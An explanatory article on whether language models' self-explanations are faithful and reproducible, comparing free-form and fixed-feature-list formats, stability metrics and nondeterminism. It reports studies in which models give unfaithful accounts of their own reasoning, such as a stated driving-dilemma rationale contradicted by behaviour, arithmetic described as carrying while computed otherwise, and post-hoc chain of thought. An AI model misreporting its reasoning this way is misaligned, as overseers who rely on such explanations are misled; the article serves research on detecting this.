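# Free-form and fixed-format self-explanations of language models: reproducibility and faithfulness

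## What a self-explanation is, and what makes it faithful or reproducible

A self-explanation is the reasons a language model gives for its own decision when asked. People who oversee models read these explanations to find errors, to decide how far to rely on an answer, or to send a doubtful case to a human. Self-explanations are easy to obtain because the model writes them along with the decision. A self-explanation is faithful if the stated reasons are true of the decision. Reproducibility is a separate property, which an explanation has if the model would give the same reasons when asked again.

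Take an invented case. A bank has a model that matches clients with financial advisors. One client is 58, married, owns a printing firm, has between one and two million dollars to invest and wants an income in retirement. The model recommends Advisor 7. An employee asks why and leaves the wording to the model, which answers:

> The client will want to stop working within a few years, and most of her wealth is in the firm. She also seems uneasy about risk. Advisor 7 is patient and has guided other owners through a sale.

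The employee then asks for the three fields of the client's record that mattered most, in order, and the model answers:

> 1. Age
> 2. Financial goals
> 3. Business owner

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment like this in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, with 100 synthetic clients, 18 fields per client and 13 advisors to choose from.

The prose answer is a free-form explanation because the model chose both the wording and the reasons. For the short list, the model had to pick from a closed set of names, called a fixed feature list. A feature is a part of the input that someone can change on its own, such as the client's age. The features a model names are its cited features. Here, the model cited three of the record's 18 fields and left 15 uncited.

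Free-text explanations can include background knowledge that isn't in the input, which is why *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) favours them over highlighted words from the input. They are also harder to check. For example, "stop working within a few years" might refer to age, financial goals or both, and the record has no field for the client's unease about risk.

### Reasons given after the decision and reasoning written before it

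In the advisor case, the model decides and then justifies its decision. With chain of thought, it writes out its reasoning step by step before giving the answer. These two kinds of text behave differently, although both account for an answer and people often treat them as the same thing.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had one model predict how each of three small open-weight models would answer a new question about a passage, with and without the answering model's explanation of an earlier answer. Justifications written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by about 3 to 4.5 percentage points, while chain of thought raised it by 18 to 24. Much of the gain from chain of thought is probably help with the passage rather than insight into a particular model, since Llama 3's chain of thought still added 18 points on average when used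 to predict the other two models' answers.

A model may not work out its reasoning and answer in the order it writes them. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of five small instruction-tuned models, taken at the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the classifiers could already predict the model's final answer. They did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. So a small model may be rationalising on easy questions even when it writes its reasoning first, but the reasoning seems to contribute to the answer on questions that require it.

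### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the decision. The prose answer about the printing firm is very plausible, but the model might have picked Advisor 7 because that advisor came first in the list. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge acts on the explanation.

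People cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it carefully. If they understood the model well enough to grade its explanation, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, the help an explanation gives a user towards some goal, as separate from the other two qualities. A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows why. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

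There is evidence that convincing text misleads readers. In the user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants could not check the answers, and both reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made them more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong. This finding is about persuasion rather than faithfulness, since an incorrect answer can still come with a faithful explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) bears more directly on faithfulness, because the models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. A prompt that guided them with rationales produced smaller edits that were closer to the evidence humans would pick but changed the model's decision less often, which made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

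Testing faithfulness requires a more precise definition than "reflects the reasoning". *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines it in terms of a factor inserted into the input. I is 1 if the insertion changes the decision and 0 if it does not, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the factor and 0 if it does not. The explanation is faithful about that factor when M = I, so it is unfaithful if it cites a factor that made no difference or omits one that did.

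Real explanations will rarely pass a faithfulness test for every factor. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it must lose information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. For example, three field names out of 18 cannot fully explain the choice of Advisor 7.

### Reproducibility

Reproducibility is the degree to which a model gives the same explanation when someone repeats the same query. It is attractive because it is easy to measure, but people can mistake it for a sign of honesty.

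Suppose the bank's model always gives "age" as the reason for its recommendation. Its explanations are perfectly reproducible. But when the employee changes the client's age from 58 to 30, the model still recommends Advisor 7, and changing the ages of the next hundred clients doesn't change their recommendations either, so the model has given the same wrong reason each time.

Suppose instead that a model does choose by closeness to retirement. Asked three times for its reason, it writes that the client is "near retirement", that "her working life is almost over" and that "she will need an income soon". A program that compares the wording will count three different reasons, although all three express the same true reason. If age and financial goals both affect the choice, a model can also cite age in one explanation and financial goals in the next, so its reason changes even though neither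 explanation is false.

A fixed feature list prevents models from describing the same feature in different words. Pawar and colleagues found that far fewer ranked positions changed on a repeated query when models had to use the given field names. They present this as a reason to choose the format, but state that it is not evidence that the cited features drove the decision.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, measured reproducibility and faithfulness on 150 medical exam questions. To measure reproducibility, they asked six models each question ten times and scored how similar the written reasoning was from one run to the next. To measure faithfulness, they removed from the question each clinical concept a model had cited and checked whether its answer changed.

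| Model | Similarity of reasoning text | Share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the least stable text of the six models but the highest score for citing concepts that mattered, while MiniMax had nearly the most stable text and the lowest score. Changes in the models' answers don't explain the gap, because the two models repeated their answers about equally often. However, six models is a small sample, and the similarity score is sensitive to rewording. DeepSeek-R1 was also slightly more consistent in which concepts it cited (an overlap of 0.11, against 0.06 for MiniMax), though both figures are very low. These results suggest that stable text is weak evidence of faithfulness, but they don't show that unstable text is a good sign.

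### Why tests look at behaviour, and what they miss

Researchers mostly test a model's stated reasons by changing the input and watching the decision, because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare them with. If the employee changes only the client's age and the model switches to Advisor 3, age mattered, and an explanation that left it out was incomplete. A controlled change like this is called an intervention. Pawar and colleagues use two kinds, one that changes a single feature and one that keeps a single feature while masking the other changeable ones.

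Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In one example of an unfaithful explanation, GPT-5.2 faced a driving dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. An observer who believed this would have predicted that it would also go straight with the genders swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it swerved.

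These tests have known weaknesses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may answer the same input differently on a second run, that a stray comma may change the output, and that a model may ignore the altered input and answer from what it learned in training. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) adds that an edit can shift the model's attention to something else. For example, a 30-year-old client who wants a retirement income is unusual, and the model might choose a new advisor because of that unusual combination rather than the client's age.

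Repeated trials and careful edits reduce these problems, but a false explanation can pass even a perfectly run behavioural test. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. An observer who believed that explanation would predict the model's answer to every sum the model gets right, so the explanation would do very well in a behavioural test despite being a false account of the computation.

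Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified the assumption that fails here, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the existing tests measure self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs, and that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They seem right about internal faithfulness. The behavioural question may still matter most to the bank, because it wants to know which facts about a client would change the recommendation. But a test in which age changed the recommendation would not show how the model used age.

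Some researchers check explanations against a model's internal states. Bhan and colleagues asked models questions that need an intermediate step, such as the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. They took the intermediate name from the model's explanation (here, Ingmar Bergman) and searched for it in the internal states that led to the answer. For the largest model on their main dataset, Gemma 2 27B, they found the name in 69% of the cases where the answer was correct. The method needs access to a model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack, and the search tool may miss a name that is present. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) has a related aim and trains models to describe their internal mechanisms rather than only their likely outputs.

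### From film reviews to client records

In an early systematic study, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to explain each verdict. The explanation either scored the importance of every word or listed only the top few, and it came either before or after the verdict. They compared these explanations with two post-hoc attribution methods, outside procedures that estimate each feature's influence by querying the model on altered inputs. Occlusion deletes one word at a time, and LIME deletes random groups of words and fits a regression to the results. No method was clearly the most faithful, although they identified very different words as important. The tests may have been too coarse to distinguish them, because ChatGPT reported its confidence in round numbers,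 and when it explained first, deleting a single word left that number unchanged for 82.6% of words. Asking for explanations also lowered accuracy, from 92% to between 80% and 88%.

Later work uses stronger models and inputs with named fields. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, mostly on records of patients, employees and bank customers. Every model's explanations helped other models predict its decisions, but 5% to 15% of explanations misled all the predictors. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This is evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that a model has no access to the process behind its output, but it does not show that the access is good.

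Pawar and colleagues studied the same question for explanations given as ranked lists of field names, using Claude, GPT and Gemini models up to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. One difficulty for Huang and colleagues was that removing a word from a film review damages the sentence, and the model can often guess the missing word. Named fields avoid this problem because a client record is still an ordinary record after its age field is changed.

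## Choosing how freely the model may state its reasons

People call an explanation "structured" when the model had to follow a format, but the word covers five constraints. A prompt can separately fix the syntax (prose or JSON, a text format that programs read easily), the vocabulary, the number of reasons, their ranking, and whether each reason has a numerical score.

Pawar and colleagues compared 13 prompts that varied output format and vocabulary separately. One required strict JSON but let the model name the reasons in its own words, while another accepted plain text but required names from the fixed list. Because all 13 asked for exactly three ranked reasons, even the free-vocabulary prompts gave the model much less freedom than it had in the prose answer about the printing firm.

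| Constraint | What it makes testable | What it keeps the model from expressing |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax, such as JSON | Whether the answer is complete; a program can also find each reason without guessing where it ends | Very little, since one JSON field can hold a whole paragraph |
| Closed vocabulary | Whether a cited feature affects the decision, because each name points to something a tester can change | Reasons not on the list, combinations, thresholds, direction of effect |
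| Fixed number of reasons | Whether the model picked the strongest features, since it cannot pass by naming all of them | That only one thing mattered, or that six did |
| Ranking | Whether features named earlier have more influence | Ties, and reasons that count only together |
| Numerical scores | Whether the gaps between features match the gaps in their influence | That it cannot tell how much a reason counted |

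Adding a constraint sometimes lets a model express what another constraint prevented. If a model must name three features but only age mattered, requiring scores would let it give age 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, although whether such scores mean anything needs its own test. The closed vocabulary accounts for most of the gain in testability and most of the loss in what the model can express.

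### What a closed list leaves out

An off-list reason is one that a model gives in its own words and that matches no name on the list, such as the client's unease about risk. Pawar and colleagues' list has a larger gap, because all 18 names are fields of the client's record. They prompt the model to judge how well each advisor's practice focus, usual clients, asset range and approach fit the client. The main reason for a recommendation could therefore be "Advisor 7 mostly works with people who have one to two million dollars", but the model couldn't give that reason using the list. It also couldn't report that it favours whichever advisor comes first. Such a list is reasonable in a study of client features, but an employee who sees three client fields might conclude that nothing about the advisors affected the recommendation.

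A list of fields also doesn't show how the fields combine. If the bank's model sends clients to Advisor 3 only if they are both young and wealthy, it cites age and investible assets for a 32-year-old with four million dollars. It would cite the same two fields if being young or being wealthy were enough, but the two rules treat a wealthy 60-year-old differently. Changing one field at a time can also mislead. Either change moves the 32-year-old to another advisor under the "both" rule, but neither does under the "either" rule, so both fields then look irrelevant even though together they decided the outcome. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly object that tests which remove parts of the input assume each part contributes independently.

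A bare field name also omits thresholds and direction. The employee can't tell from "age" whether the model would have treated a client of 54 like one of 58, or from "business owner" whether this counted in favour of Advisor 7 or against the other twelve. Whoever writes the list can include some of this information with names such as "close to retirement", but then has to guess in advance which thresholds the model uses.

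Requiring exactly three reasons causes a different problem. Even if only age mattered, the model must name two more fields, and a reader can't tell which of the three was the real reason. The requirement can also make the selection uninformative. In Pawar and colleagues' other task, models rated how risky a user's prompt was, and each prompt contained three or four of eight risk categories. When a prompt contained three, a model that named only risks that were present had to name all of them, so only the order of its answer was informative.

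### What free text costs

In free-form prose, a model can describe thresholds, single reasons and combinations of reasons, though it may not do so. This freedom also makes its explanations harder to check.

The most visible drawback of free-form explanations is that paraphrase can make one reason look like several, but vagueness is probably worse. If a model writes that Advisor 7 is "a good overall fit", no change to the client's record could show that this explanation is wrong.

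Other reasons are specific enough but match no single input field. The prose answer about the printing firm contains several:

- "Most of her wealth is in the firm" is about how the client's investible assets compare with her net worth. A tester could raise the investible assets and leave net worth alone, which would lower the firm's share. But that also gives her more money to invest, and either change could bring in a new advisor.
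- For "She also seems uneasy about risk", a tester could add a sentence stating that the client is comfortable with risk. If the recommendation then changed, the model would be sensitive to attitudes to risk, but it might still not have inferred any unease from the original record.
- Advisor 7's experience with owners who sold their firms is testable, if the advisor's biography mentions it. The tester has to edit the advisor's record and leave the client's alone.

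Reasons outside the fixed list can sometimes be tested, but someone must design the edits by hand for each explanation. With a fixed list, a program can apply the same changes to every client.

Omissions are also harder to interpret in free text. If a free-text explanation doesn't mention education, the model may have given it no weight or may just have kept the answer short. A fixed list that includes "education" reduces this ambiguity, because the model was shown the option and didn't select it.

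### Open and closed questions in surveys

Survey researchers have long faced the same choice with people. Their results are only an analogy for language models, but they show how strongly a list of options can shape people's answers.

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser on what people most want from a job. Some respondents answered in their own words and others chose from five options. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports a similar comparison made after the 2008 US presidential election, when pollsters asked voters which issue mattered most to their vote.

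| Question | Answer | With a list | In their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people want from a job | Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| | Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| | Something not on the list | 1% | nearly 60% |
| Issue that decided the vote | The economy | 58% | 35% |
| | Something not on the list | 8% | 43% |

Coding may explain part of the difference in the job experiment, since the closest category to "accomplishment" among the open answers was "stimulating work". The list of options may also have been poor, since many people who answered freely wanted pleasant work or good conditions, and neither was an option. Schuman and Presser therefore rebuilt the list from the free answers and ran the experiment again. The new options still covered only 58% of the free answers.

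The format changed the conclusions as well as the totals. In the original experiment, men valued pay and advancement more than women did when respondents chose from the list, but the free answers showed no such difference.

*Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons for Their Behavior* (Lau and McHenry, 2014) provides the closest human parallel to a model's self-explanation, because its respondents had to explain their own conduct. Lau and McHenry surveyed 608 owners and managers of small and medium businesses in Addis Ababa. Among those who did not advertise, 34% gave more than one reason when the interviewer read out a list, compared with 18% and 23% in two versions without a list. Across the survey, respondents who heard a list also gave more reasons that people might be embarrassed to volunteer. Lau and McHenry treat both effects as improvements, but they could not check which reasons were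 true. Someone who hears a plausible reason may agree to it even if it did not influence their behavior.

A list can therefore remind people of a real reason or suggest a false one. Reminding should matter less for the bank's model, which has all 18 fields in its input in either format. Suggestion might still matter, because listing a reason implies that it would be acceptable. The survey percentages don't measure how large that effect is in a model.

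The survey experiments can't settle which format is more truthful either. Kalton and Schuman point out that there is no outside record of people's opinions to check their answers against, so most of these experiments can show that two formats disagree but not which is better. Schuman and Presser did find indirect evidence that a well-made closed question is sometimes more valid. But *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* argues that closed questions came to dominate surveys because free answers were harder and more expensive to code, not because they had proved to be poor measures of opinion. Fixed feature lists are appealing partly for the same convenience. Someone testing a model has an advantage over a pollster, though, because they can change one fact in the input and run the model again.

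### A checklist with legal force

US lenders may choose from a standard list of reasons when they refuse credit, but only if the reasons they choose are accurate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supplies sample forms with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. If the true reason isn't on the checklist, ticking the closest one does not satisfy the rule, according to the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation, requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and forbids lenders that use credit scoring to leave out a principal one. Lenders need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may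 give "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. In a circular in the Federal Register (2024), the CFPB applied these requirements to AI: if an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too broad. The CFPB withdrew that circular and 66 other guidance documents in May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and its regulation. The regulation has since changed, but the three principal amendments in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes.

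### Writing the list

A good feature name refers to something a tester can change on its own. Most of Pawar and colleagues' names do this. For example, a tester can change business ownership from yes to no, or move age to a different band. But two of the names, "other considerations" and "preferences", stand for short free-text fields, so a model that cites "preferences" could mean anything written there.

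The level of detail can also affect how often an option is chosen, at least by people. In 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. The other half chose between domestic policy and "the war on terrorism", and 52% chose the war on terrorism, although it is only one part of foreign policy. Similarly, replacing "wealth" with "investible assets" on a feature list may change when the model cites that feature.

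#### Overlapping fields

Pew also advises that options should not overlap. The client record breaks this rule with annual income, total net worth and investible assets, all of which indicate how rich the client is. If the model cares only about wealth in general, three things can go wrong:

- It may cite a different one of the three fields each time, which looks like instability although the reason is the same.
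- It may cite all three and fill the whole explanation with one reason.
- A tester who lowers only the client's income may see no change, because her net worth still shows that she is rich. A true reason then fails the test.

Changing one field can also produce an impossible client, such as one with more money to invest than she owns. Merging the three fields into "wealth" and changing them together avoids this. But the advisors' records list what assets their clients typically have, so the model may be matching on investible assets in particular, and a merged feature would hide that. Keeping separate names and testing the fields both singly and as a group preserves the detail but requires more queries.

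#### "Other" and "none"

An "other" option is worth including, but it can miss many of the reasons the list leaves out. In Pew's 2008 survey, only 8% of voters who were given five options named an issue outside them, though they were free to do so, compared with 43% of voters who had no list. A model's rare use of "other" is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete. A better check is to collect free explanations of some decisions first and see which reasons are missing from the list. Pew recommends this kind of pilot for questionnaires, though Schuman and Presser's rebuilt list shows that a pilot can still miss some reasons. The free explanations should come from separate queries or from before the model has seen the list, because Pew's respondents were much more likely to mention ideas in an open answer if an earlier closed question had raised them.

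"No further reason" should be a visible option too. Kalton and Schuman describe surveys that asked about two proposed laws hardly anyone could have known of. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion anyway, but the share fell to 10% or less when "no opinion" was one of the choices. A model that must fill in three reasons has even less opportunity to decline than those respondents, who could at least volunteer that they didn't know.

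#### How many reasons, and in what order

The CFPB considers more than four reasons for a credit denial unlikely to help the applicant, though it sets no fixed number. Pew suggests offering four or five options in most questions, largely because people struggle to keep more in mind. This difficulty is no reason to shorten a list for a language model. The length of the model's answer matters more, since a person will probably have to read it.

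Pawar and colleagues tried longer answers in a small pilot, in which GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off ranked all 18 fields for 40 clients. They gave each field a necessity score, the share of trials in which changing it changed the recommendation. The average fell from 0.359 for the third field to 0.208 for the fourth, which gives some support for stopping at three. However, in 55% of the responses, at least one field below third place scored higher than the lowest-scoring of the top three. In the prompt-risk task, the fourth feature scored higher on average than the third. Pawar and colleagues do not claim to have found the best length.

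Asking for "up to three" reasons is a reasonable compromise when the explanation is for a reader, because the model can stop at one. Asking for "exactly three" suits an experiment that compares models or repeated runs, because every answer then has the same number of reasons.

The order in which a prompt lists the field names may affect which ones a model cites. People reading a list tend to favour options near the top, so Pew shuffles many of its lists. In Pawar and colleagues' published prompt, financial goals come first, investible assets second and age fourth, and these three were among the fields that models cited most. They also had a large measured influence on the recommendations, so their position may not be why models cited them. Shuffling the names between queries would show whether position contributed.

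### The advisor case under two lists

With the 18 field names and exactly three reasons required, the bank's model explained its choice of Advisor 7 by age, financial goals and business ownership. Suppose the bank now writes a shorter list:

- Closeness to retirement (age and the importance of a retirement plan)
- Wealth (income, net worth and investible assets)
- Business ownership
- Financial goals
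- Another detail about the client
- The advisor's experience or approach
- Other (describe it)
- No further reason

The new prompt asks for up to three reasons and lets the model join two entries that mattered only in combination. For the same client and the same recommendation, it might answer:

> 1. Closeness to retirement
> 2. Business ownership together with wealth
> 3. The advisor's experience or approach

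This answer tells the employee more. It suggests why the client's age mattered, cites a combination of factors, and includes a reason about the advisor. It also takes more work to test. To test the first reason, the tester has to change age and the importance of a retirement plan together, so if the model then picks a new advisor, either field could be responsible. Testing the second takes three versions of the record: one without the business, one with less wealth, and one with both changes. Testing the third requires editing Advisor 7's own record.

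The shorter list still has some overlap. This client's financial goal is an income in retirement, so the model could file the same consideration under "financial goals" or "closeness to retirement". A program that compared the names in the new answer with those in the old one would find only business ownership in both, even though the two answers could describe the same decision equally well. The bank therefore has to choose one list before it starts counting how often the model's reasons change.

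## Measuring whether an explanation repeats

Pawar and colleagues measured repetition by sending a model the same input again and comparing its ranked reasons position by position. Positional instability is the share of positions whose text changes:

> positional instability = positions with different text ÷ all positions

The score is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if no position matches. Pawar and colleagues tested how a fixed feature list affects the score by comparing two prompts that differed only in whether the model had to use the given feature names.

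| Task | Free vocabulary | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommendation | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Prompt-risk monitoring | 0.858 | 0.240 |

In the advisor task, an average of 2.8 of the three positions changed when the model chose its own words, compared with 0.7 when it used the list. The drop is large in both tasks, but it doesn't show that the model's reasons became that much more stable.

### What the score counts

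Suppose the bank's model explains in its own words that it chose Advisor 7 because the client is near retirement, wants an income from her savings and owns a business. When asked again, it writes that her working life is almost over, that she needs her money to support her and that she runs her own firm. The reasons and their order are the same, but the wording differs in all three positions, so positional instability is 3/3, or 1.0.

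Now suppose the model has to use field names. It first answers "age, financial goals, business owner" and then "financial goals, age, business owner". The score is 2/3 because two of the three positions changed, although the model cited the same fields both times. If it had kept age and financial goals in place and replaced business owner with education, the score would have been 1/3. Swapping two reasons therefore raises the score twice as much as replacing one.

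The fall from 0.929 to 0.235 could have two causes. Fixed names prevent the model from rewording its reasons, and this lowers the score even if the model is no more consistent than before. They may also make the model more consistent in which reasons it cites, for example because it can no longer switch between vague or off-list ones. Pawar and colleagues don't measure how much each contributes.

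Assigning each free-text reason to a field and then scoring the free answers again would separate the two causes. If the score dropped to 0.25, paraphrase would account for nearly the whole fall, but if it stayed at 0.80, most of the fall would have come from a change in the reasons themselves.

### Overlap, order and meaning

People who build statistical models have a similar problem when automatic selection of input variables gives a different result on each run. Researchers have proposed many measures of this stability (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018, *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*). Two simple measures are useful for self-explanations.

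Jaccard overlap compares which features the two answers cite. If A and B are the two sets of cited features, it divides the number they share by the number that appear in either:

> J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Kendall's tau compares order. It takes every pair of features that both answers cite and counts the pairs that come in the same order (C) and the pairs that come in the opposite order (D). With m shared features:

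> τ = (C − D) ÷ (m(m − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

Both measures compare features that a program can recognise as the same, so a person or another model must first assign each reason in a free-text explanation to a field. The table compares several second answers with a first answer that cited age, financial goals and business ownership, in that order.

| Second answer | Positional instability | Jaccard overlap | Kendall's tau |
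|---|---|---|---|
| Same reasons and order, reworded | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| The reworded answer after mapping to fields | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Financial goals, age, business owner | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Age, financial goals, education | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Education, age, financial goals | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Jaccard overlap ignores order, so it can't detect that the model has demoted its main reason. Tau ignores any feature that only one answer cites, so it is perfect in the last two rows even though education has replaced business ownership. Tau is also very coarse for short lists, since with two shared features it can only be 1 or −1. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) introduced distance measures for lists that name only the top few items. One way to compare such lists is to rank every unnamed feature below the named ones. In the fourth row, business ownership then ranks above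 education in the first answer and below it in the second, so the replacement counts as a reversed pair.

Mapping reasons to fields removes differences in wording, but also real differences within a field. "She is close to retirement" and "she is young enough to take risks" both become "age", although they contradict each other. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a method that could avoid this because it needs no list of fields. A model scores how well each reason a human gave matches each reason an AI gave, from 0 to 1, and the total comes from the best one-to-one pairing. The one-to-one rule stops a single broad reason from matching several specific ones. The same method could compare two runs of one model, though the result would depend on how the matching model scores the reasons.

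When the answers are only field names, none of these scores captures the direction of a feature's influence. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Of these, 21 counted different top features as disagreement, 19 counted a different direction of influence, and 18 counted a different order. Krishna and colleagues built measures from these answers, including rank agreement, which is the share of top features that hold the same position in both lists. When the field names are fixed, rank agreement equals 1 minus positional instability.

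The choice of measure can decide whether a model looks stable. When Bolla and colleagues repeated their medical questions, the reasoning texts scored between 0.66 and 0.89 on a measure that compares numerical representations of meaning, but the Jaccard overlap of the key factors the models named was only 0.03 to 0.13. Varied wording probably explains part of the gap, since two names for one symptom may count as different factors. The text measure probably overstates consistency, because two arguments about the same patient will resemble each other even if they rest on different evidence.

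### How much repetition chance would produce

A repetition score is hard to interpret without knowing what random answers would score. Suppose a model picks three of the 18 client fields at random and puts them in random order. Each position then has a 1 in 18 chance of holding the same field as last time, so the expected instability is 17/18, or about 0.94. The free-vocabulary score of 0.929 is close to this, but that doesn't mean the models chose their reasons at random, because free text has no fixed set of 18 names.

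Explanations are more likely to repeat by chance in the prompt-risk task, because each prompt contains only three or four risks (Pawar and colleagues call these "active features"). A model that recognises the active risks but ranks them at random has an instability of 2/3 with three risks and 3/4 with four. The fixed-name scores of 0.235 and 0.240 are nearly equal, but the advisor score is about a quarter of its chance level and the prompt-risk score is about a third.

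Set overlap depends even more on the number of options. When a prompt has three active risks, all three must be chosen. When it has four, each choice of three leaves out only one, so any two choices share at least two risks and their Jaccard overlap is at least 0.5. Random choices of three have an average overlap of 0.625 with four risks, but only 0.11 with 18 client fields.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this. If each answer picks k of n features, two random answers share k²/n of them on average. Kuncheva's index subtracts this from the number actually shared, r, and rescales the result so that identical sets score 1 and random sets average 0:

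> index = (r − k²/n) ÷ (k − k²/n)

Suppose two answers each list three features and have two in common. With 18 fields to choose from, the index is 0.6. With four active risks, it is −1/3, because the answers must share at least two features. With only three active risks, the index is undefined, because both answers must list all three.

When consistency is measured by how often a model gives its most common answer, the chance level is higher than the chance of picking one particular option, because random answers rarely spread evenly across the options. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked language models multiple-choice questions about healthcare decisions ten times each and measured consistency this way. The median was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. The paper compares this with chance levels of 20% for five options and 14% for seven, which are the chances of picking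 one particular option. If a model answered at random, its most common answer would make up about 38% of the ten on average with five options. With seven, it would make up at least 20%, because at least two of the ten answers must be the same. The models were still much more consistent than chance, but by less than the paper suggests.

Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat. A model that cites age, financial goals and investible assets for every client will repeat its explanation perfectly for each one and score above any random baseline. A tester can detect this by comparing the explanations for different clients. If they overlap as much as repeated explanations for the same client, the repetition is not evidence of how the model handled that client.

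### Repeating the query on one model

Explanations can repeat across runs, prompts or models. Testing across runs means sending the same model the same prompt and input again, as Pawar and colleagues' comparison does to measure positional instability. Testing across prompts means rewording the request but keeping the case the same. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), for example, used Kendall's tau to compare explanations that models gave under different prompts. A model can do very well on one test and badly on another, so a report that an explanation is "stable" should state what the tester varied.

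A model can respond differently to identical queries even at temperature 0, the setting Pawar and colleagues used. At this setting, the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which in theory removes all randomness. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

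Thinking Machines traced the variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, and sometimes a different token then gets the highest score. When the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

These rounding differences matter most when the leading options are about equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a significant effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1. If age and financial goals are nearly tied for first place, a tiny numerical change can swap them and produce an instability of 2/3. Free prose is more exposed than a list of three names because its wording can branch at many more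 points.

Users of commercial models can't usually fix the order of addition, and the settings they can control don't guarantee repeatable output. Google's models accept a seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to return the same response. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0, as *M-GATE* (2026) reports from a test of grammar and translation. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models Pawar and colleagues used, ignores the temperature setting when accessed through OpenRouter, according to that platform's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Testers should therefore measure repetition even when they have asked for deterministic output.

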